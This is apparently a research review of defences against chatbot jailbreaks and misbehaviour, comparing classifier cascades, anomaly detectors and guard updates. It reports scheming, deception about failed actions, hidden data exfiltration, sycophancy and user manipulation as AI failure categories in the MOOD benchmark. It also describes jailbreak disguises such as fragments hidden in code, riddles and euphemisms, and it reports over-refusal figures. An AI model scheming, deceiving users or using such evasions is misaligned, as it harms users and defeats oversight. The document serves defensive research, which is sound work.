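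Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past a prototype classifier with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any question in a domain. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of the 405 people invited got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, trained on chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. This version refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

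### Checking answers together with questions

Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered fragments of a question through long computer code and told the chatbot to reassemble them. Others had the chatbot reply in riddles or call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings". Such answers look harmless when checked without the question.

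This is the same problem as with the poem, except that the metaphors are in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues address it with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To reduce computation, they then used a small detector to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger detector. In the final version, the first detector is a linear probe on the chatbot's activations.

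Paid attackers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The compute column shows extra computing as an index, with the older design at 100.

| Version | Extra computing | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real users' requests refused |
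|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running the chatbot. The saving is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The versions also protected different chatbots, and the questions and rewards changed over time. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

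The drop in refusals is also smaller than the headline drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. A rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer versions refused less than the final one. These figures count every refusal, including any justified ones, so the false-alarm rate could be lower.

Disguising an answer can also make it less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, two attacks of this kind cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74% to 32% and 49%, so an attacker who gets past the classifier this way may receive poor instructions.

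### New techniques and new harms

A constitution sorts requests by harm, so it covers a request written in verse for a chemical weapon without needing an update. If the input check misses the request, the output check may still catch the answer. Neither check covers harms outside the constitution, so a classifier whose constitution covers only chemical weapons will probably let through even a plainly worded request for help with fraud.

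Waibl and colleagues found gaps in the coverage of Microsoft's analyze-text, a moderation service designed around hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In a single run, it caught at least 90% of requests involving hate speech, sexual content or self-harm, but only 13% of those that violated privacy and 7% of those for help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.2, with no list of harms in its prompt, caught 93% of the privacy requests and almost 100% of the cyberattack requests.

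But a general model applies its own standard of what counts as harmful. GPT-5.2 caught only 67% of the self-harm requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38%. In the first BELLS study, the six general models flagged between 3% and 30% of the "expert advice" requests, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 47%. The companion post suggests that such results may reflect the developers' safety policies rather than a lack of ability. A defender with stricter rules than the model's would have to state them in the prompt.

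Sharma and colleagues respond to a new harm by adding it to the constitution, generating new examples and retraining. This can be quick because a language model writes the examples, so the defender doesn't have to wait for real attacks.

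## Combining detectors and adding a new category

A defender can run a detector for known attacks together with a check for unfamiliar inputs. A new attack then has to get past both, and the inputs the check flags can serve as the first examples of a new category.

### One attack through a combined system

Suppose a chatbot service receives a million prompts a day, and 100 of them are weapons requests written as poems, which nobody included in the training data. With invented numbers, the day might go like this:

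1. The known-attack detector blocks 30 of the poems because they resemble role-play. It also blocks about 1,000 harmless prompts.
2. The unfamiliarity check flags 35 of the remaining 70 poems and about 10,000 harmless prompts. The other 35 poems reach the chatbot, and nobody learns of them.
3. A reviewer looks for the 35 poems among some 10,000 flagged prompts. At 30 seconds each, reading them all takes about 84 hours. Reading a random tenth takes about eight hours and turns up three or four poems.
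4. The reviewer decides whether the poems are a new attack, a variant of an old one or harmless. A wrong label will train the detector to make the same mistake.
5. The team updates the detector. The attack keeps working until they finish, and a careless update can weaken detection of older attacks or block harmless poetry.

The drawback of the second step depends on what the service does with flagged prompts. If it blocks them, it refuses 10,000 harmless requests a day. If it only logs them, the 35 flagged poems still reach the chatbot, and the check helps only against later attacks.

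Software can shorten the review by grouping similar prompts, since 35 poems about weapons resemble each other more than 10,000 unrelated unusual prompts do. But if only ten such poems arrive each day and the reviewer looks only at groups of 30 or more, the group takes three days to appear.

### Side by side or in sequence

Macko, Pištek and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter*, describe four ways to combine the two kinds of detector in network security:

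- A known-attack detector runs first, and an anomaly detector checks whatever it passes.
- An anomaly detector runs first, and a known-attack detector sorts its alarms into known attacks, false alarms and unknown attacks.
- Both detectors check everything, and a rule or another model combines their outputs.
- An anomaly detector runs first, a known-attack detector checks what it passes, and a more precise anomaly detector checks what it flags.

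If either detector can raise the final alarm, running the known-attack detector first gives the same verdicts as running both side by side at the same thresholds. The only gain is that the anomaly detector can skip inputs the system has already blocked, which saves little computation when almost all traffic is benign.

The order matters when one detector can overrule the other. If the anomaly detector runs first and labels a known attack as normal, the detector that would have recognised it never receives it. For example, putting Xu and Liu's one-class SVM first would let through nearly all the port scans that their classifiers caught. If the later stage keeps only the alarms that match known attacks, it removes many false alarms but also dismisses every new attack. Anthropic's cascade of a small and a large detector carries a milder form of the first risk, because an attack that the first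 stage misses never reaches the second.

When detectors run side by side, majority voting has the same drawback as it does with category specialists, because the detectors trained on known attacks can outvote the ones that detect a new attack. *Prepare for Trouble and Make it Double!* (Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2021) instead feeds the scores of unsupervised detectors into a supervised classifier, along with the original measurements. Zoppi and Ceccarelli tested this on seven network datasets and on 33 versions that each left one attack out of training. The combination made fewer errors than either kind of detector alone on all seven datasets, and it detected new attacks better than the supervised classifiers did. But like any second classifier trained on known attacks, it can miss a new attack that produces an unfamiliar pattern of scores.

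### A hybrid on an internet provider's traffic

Macko and colleagues tested the layout with the known-attack detector first, using real traffic from an internet provider with some attacks added. Each input summarises the traffic from one address over three minutes. A random forest looked for known attacks, and an autoencoder trained on background traffic checked the rest. These are the results when the forest had trained on every attack type in the test:

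| System | Attacks detected, of 1,918 | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 1,859 | 4,948 | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder alone | 1,470 | 341,274 | 13.2% |
| Both in sequence | 1,914 | 341,827 | 13.2% |

The study emphasises that the hybrid detects 30% more attacks than the autoencoder with almost no extra false alarms. For a defender who already has the random forest, adding the autoencoder catches 55 more attacks but raises about 337,000 more false alarms over three days, or roughly 6,100 for each extra attack. Some of those alarms may be real attacks that nobody labelled, but an operator would still have to check them.

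The autoencoder is there to catch new attacks, so Macko and colleagues also removed attack types from the forest's training data:

| Attack left out | Examples in the test | Detected by the forest | Detected by the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 822 | 0% | 99.6% |
| Neris botnet | 985 | 0% | 64.9% |
| Denial of service | 72 | 0% | 11.1% |
| Scans of one machine by another | 7 | 100% | 100% |
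| Scans of four machines by four others | 32 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Both kinds of scan | 39 | 0% | 10.3% |

The hybrid's design assumes that a classifier misses new attacks and an anomaly detector catches them, but neither is always true. When only one kind of scan was missing from training, the forest detected it from its training on the other kind, and the autoencoder added only false alarms. When both kinds were missing, the hybrid flagged a smaller share of scans (10.3%) than of benign traffic (13.2%). It did no better on denial of service. With so few examples, both results are consistent with flagging at random.

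The spam result is also less impressive than it looks, because the dataset's creators found the spam by running anomaly detectors on real traffic and checking the results by hand. The test therefore contains only spam that an anomaly detector can find. The botnet result is the best evidence that the hybrid adds something, but Macko and colleagues never lowered the forest's threshold to the point where it raised as many false alarms as the hybrid, so the forest's 0% may understate what it could detect.

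### Seven kinds of unseen failure

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested similar combinations on conversations with AI assistants. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), covers bad behaviour by the assistant whether or not a user provoked it. To be sure that the test categories were new, they trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and left out seven kinds of failure:

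- successful jailbreaks
- deception about missing tools, such as claiming that a failed action worked
- hidden tool use, such as secretly sending a user's data to someone else
- insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant's reasoning shows that it suspects a test and hides a harmful long-term plan
- extreme sycophancy, meaning flattery at the expense of truth
- attempts to control the user

The guards were combined with four measures of how unfamiliar a conversation is. The first was the highest score from an ensemble of five guards, which should rise when the guards disagree. The second was perplexity, which measures how improbable a conversation is to a language model trained on safe ones. The third was the Mahalanobis distance between the guard's internal values for a conversation and its values for safe conversations. The fourth was the uncertainty that an instruction-following model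 reported when asked.

Apart from the ensemble, the combined score was

guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score.

λ was set, without using the unseen failures, to the largest value that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table gives detection rates for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last row gives the average over the seven unseen failures.

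| Failure | Guard | Five guards | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both | With reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 52.5% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
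| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 48.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 77.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 34.0% |

The published averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard and 45.7% with both scores, because they include familiar unsafe conversations. Every system in the table caught about 91% of those.

Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance helped most with jailbreaks and scheming. They gave almost no help with the tool and code failures, although Feng and colleagues had expected those failures to look very different from the training data. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few strange words in a long tool call barely change it. The five guards didn't help because they made nearly the same judgements.

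The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the defender accepts. In a separate set of results that includes the familiar failures, using perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both added 4 to 12 percentage points at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 1 to 2 points at 0.5%. The 0.5% rate corresponds to about 11 of the 2,160 safe test conversations, so the small gains at that rate are uncertain.

### Does a small guard with a score beat a large one?

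Feng and colleagues report that adding unfamiliarity scores to a guard helps more than making the guard 20 times larger. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard built on Qwen2.5 detected 36.7% of failures on average when combined with both scores, while a 32-billion-parameter guard alone detected 36.0%. Excluding familiar failures, the averages are 29.9% and 28.5%.

I would treat this as a tie. The small system caught more scheming (43% against 25%) but fewer attempts to control the user (74% against 86%). The small guard caught 36% of the scheming even without the scores, so much of its lead there doesn't come from measuring unfamiliarity. The result also doesn't hold for the Gemma guards. The 2-billion-parameter version with both scores averaged 34.8%, less than the 9-billion and 27-billion versions averaged without them. Still, matching a much larger guard is useful if computing is expensive, even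 though perplexity requires a second small model.

The scores can also cause false alarms for harmless users. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. After the team added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance score, its false alarms fell to 7.6% and average detection on the main test stayed the same. They didn't test harmful Swahili conversations, which may have become harder to detect.

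### Several narrow guards against one broad guard

MOOD also comes closer than the tests on prompts described earlier to comparing specialists with a single detector on a missing category. For each failure, Feng and colleagues trained six guards on the original data plus one of the other six failures each, and counted a detection if any guard fired. They compared this with one guard trained on the original data plus all six. These are the detection rates with Gemma 2 2B for six of the failures:

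| Failure left out | Original guard | Six narrow guards, any fires | One broad guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 27.4% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| Missing tools | 0.1% | 16.7% | 8.0% |
| Hidden tool use | 0.0% | 7.5% | 22.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Scheming | 14.4% | 36.1% | 70.2% |
| Sycophancy | 35.8% | 49.7% | 42.7% |

The broad guard was far better on scheming and hidden tool use, and the narrow guards were somewhat better on missing tools and sycophancy. But each narrow guard was allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations. At equal false-alarm rates, the broad guard would probably look better. With the larger Gemma 2 9B, the broad guard again did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, and results for most other failures were similar.

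This is moderate evidence for pooling. Each narrow guard was also trained on the original data, so none was a pure specialist. The added datasets contained only failures, so a guard could have learned to treat a format such as a tool call as a sign of bad behaviour. Setting the threshold on familiar conversations might not reveal the resulting false alarms.

### From flagged inputs to a new category

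Someone must identify a flagged input before it becomes useful training data. Soltani, Ousat and colleagues (2021) designed a process for this in *An Adaptable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System to Zero-Day Attacks*. A neural network rejects traffic that fits no known class, and a clustering program groups the rejected traffic. An expert then labels each group as an attack, new benign behaviour or a temporary anomaly, such as the rush when a university opens registration. The team retrains a copy of the detector while the old one keeps running, then switches traffic to the copy.

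Soltani and colleagues tested only the rejection and clustering. Their preferred network rejected between 37% and 88% of traffic from a missing attack type, depending on the type. Some of the attacks it failed to reject would still have raised an alarm under the wrong name, because the network often misclassified one kind of flood as another.

The clusters were a bigger problem. On test data, the average share of a cluster that belonged to a given attack type was between 25% and 60%, and for ten of the 11 types it was below half. An expert who gave each cluster one label would therefore mislabel a lot of traffic. The paper concludes that the clusters are good enough for labelling, but that is true only of the training data.

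*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that the security company Sangfor uses on live traffic. The system, SESG, measures how far each conversation is from its nearest training examples, groups the most distant ones and sends each group of at least 30 to the company's defensive security team. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how customers use the service, or noise.

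People still do much of the discovery. Ming and colleagues consider automatic discovery of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so staff collect them from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Staff also learned of new kinds of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. Ming and colleagues don't report how many new kinds of harm the distance score found by itself.

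### Learning from the first examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed in *Rapid Response* (2024) that developers concentrate on blocking new jailbreaks quickly instead of trying to build a defence that stops them all. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write roughly 1,000 variants of each. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on harmless prompts. Attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often. Attacks using altered versions of the strategies, such as Morse code in place of a Caesar cipher, succeeded 93.6% less often.

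Averaged over both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the team trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it used the generated variants. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but those prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples, which probably helped keep the increase small.

Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify a successful jailbreak after the chatbot has answered. They acknowledge that this may be too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. Detection after the answer works better when an attacker needs many answers, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones.

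In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the first step too. They built a small guard that flags unfamiliar prompts by Mahalanobis distance and then learns from each one. It flagged about 95% of prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak, though its training had included 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text. About 50 examples of each kind were available for updates. Detection peaked after a median of two examples (range 2 to 38), usually at 100%.

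The loss on older prompts depended on the training method. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, the F1 score on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts stayed near 85%. With full fine-tuning, it was 80.0%. A detector that flagged every prompt in that test would score 80.3%, so the fully fine-tuned guard may flag nearly every prompt.

The test also left out the hardest part of automatic updating, because Yang and colleagues updated the guard only on correctly flagged jailbreaks. In use, the check would also flag unusual harmless prompts, and if the system treated them as attacks, the guard would learn to block them. The guard reached 100% after two examples, which suggests that it learned each attack's format, but the researchers didn't test it on harmless prompts in the same formats.

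An update like this can't begin unless the unfamiliarity check flags the new attack. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six newer threats, it flagged none of the examples of two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked ordinary. It flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four.

SESG generates about 4,000 examples for each new threat, half of them harmless. For a new technique, it rewrites both harmful and harmless requests in the new style. For a new harm, it writes harmless requests on the same topic, such as how to discourage gambling. It keeps 50% to 70% of the examples, favouring those that the current guard gets wrong, and retrains the guard from its base model on every example kept so far.

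This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Those hours don't include the wait for 30 examples. In two months, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a rarely used language, because the models that write its training examples are weak in such languages.

A guard can also be updated without retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one that refreshes its stored jailbreaks and summaries of attack papers on a schedule, such as weekly.

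### A new specialist or a retrained detector

None of these studies adds the same new attack to both designs under equal conditions. RouteGuard's expansion experiment came closest, but its conditions slightly favoured the specialists. The table therefore combines evidence from different systems with inferences from the designs themselves.

| | New specialist | Retrained single detector |
|---|---|---|
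| Data | Examples of the new attack and benign inputs | The same, plus stored data from every earlier category |
| Delay | Time to train and test one model, and to update any router | 16 to 24 hours for Sangfor's guard, which has 1.7 billion parameters |
| Forgetting | Old specialists don't change, but may need stricter thresholds | Small if the team retrains on all the old data |
| False alarms | Can only add to the total if any specialist can block | Can rise or fall |

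Both designs need at least several hundred training examples, but a language model can write most of them from a few real ones. The single detector also needs more storage and computing with each added category. A defender can avoid this by updating the existing model on new examples alone, but the model is then more likely to forget earlier categories. Sangfor's guard forgot little because it retrained on all the examples, old and new. Its F1 score on requests in classical Chinese was 96.7% when it learned that category and 96.2% five updates later.

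Adding a specialist doesn't change what the existing ones have learned, but it uses up part of the false-alarm allowance. To keep total false alarms steady, the defender has to tighten the thresholds, which lowers detection of older attacks, as in the earlier worked example with 20 specialists.

Training a single detector on a new category can reduce its false alarms there. Sangfor's original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The version trained on role-play caught 97.7% and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. Adding a specialist can't bring the same improvement if any specialist can block an input, because the new one can't cancel a false alarm from an existing one. The defender would have to retrain the specialist at fault.

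A defender could add a specialist detector as a quick patch, then remove it once the general detector has learned the new category. If the specialist blocked harmless poetry, the defender could withdraw it without changing anything else.

Neither kind of update does much for the next new category. The last of the six threats in Ming and colleagues' paper hides harmful requests in mathematical symbols. As the guard learned the five earlier threats, its F1 score on this one rose only from 58% to 69%. The score reached 97% once the training data included examples of this threat.
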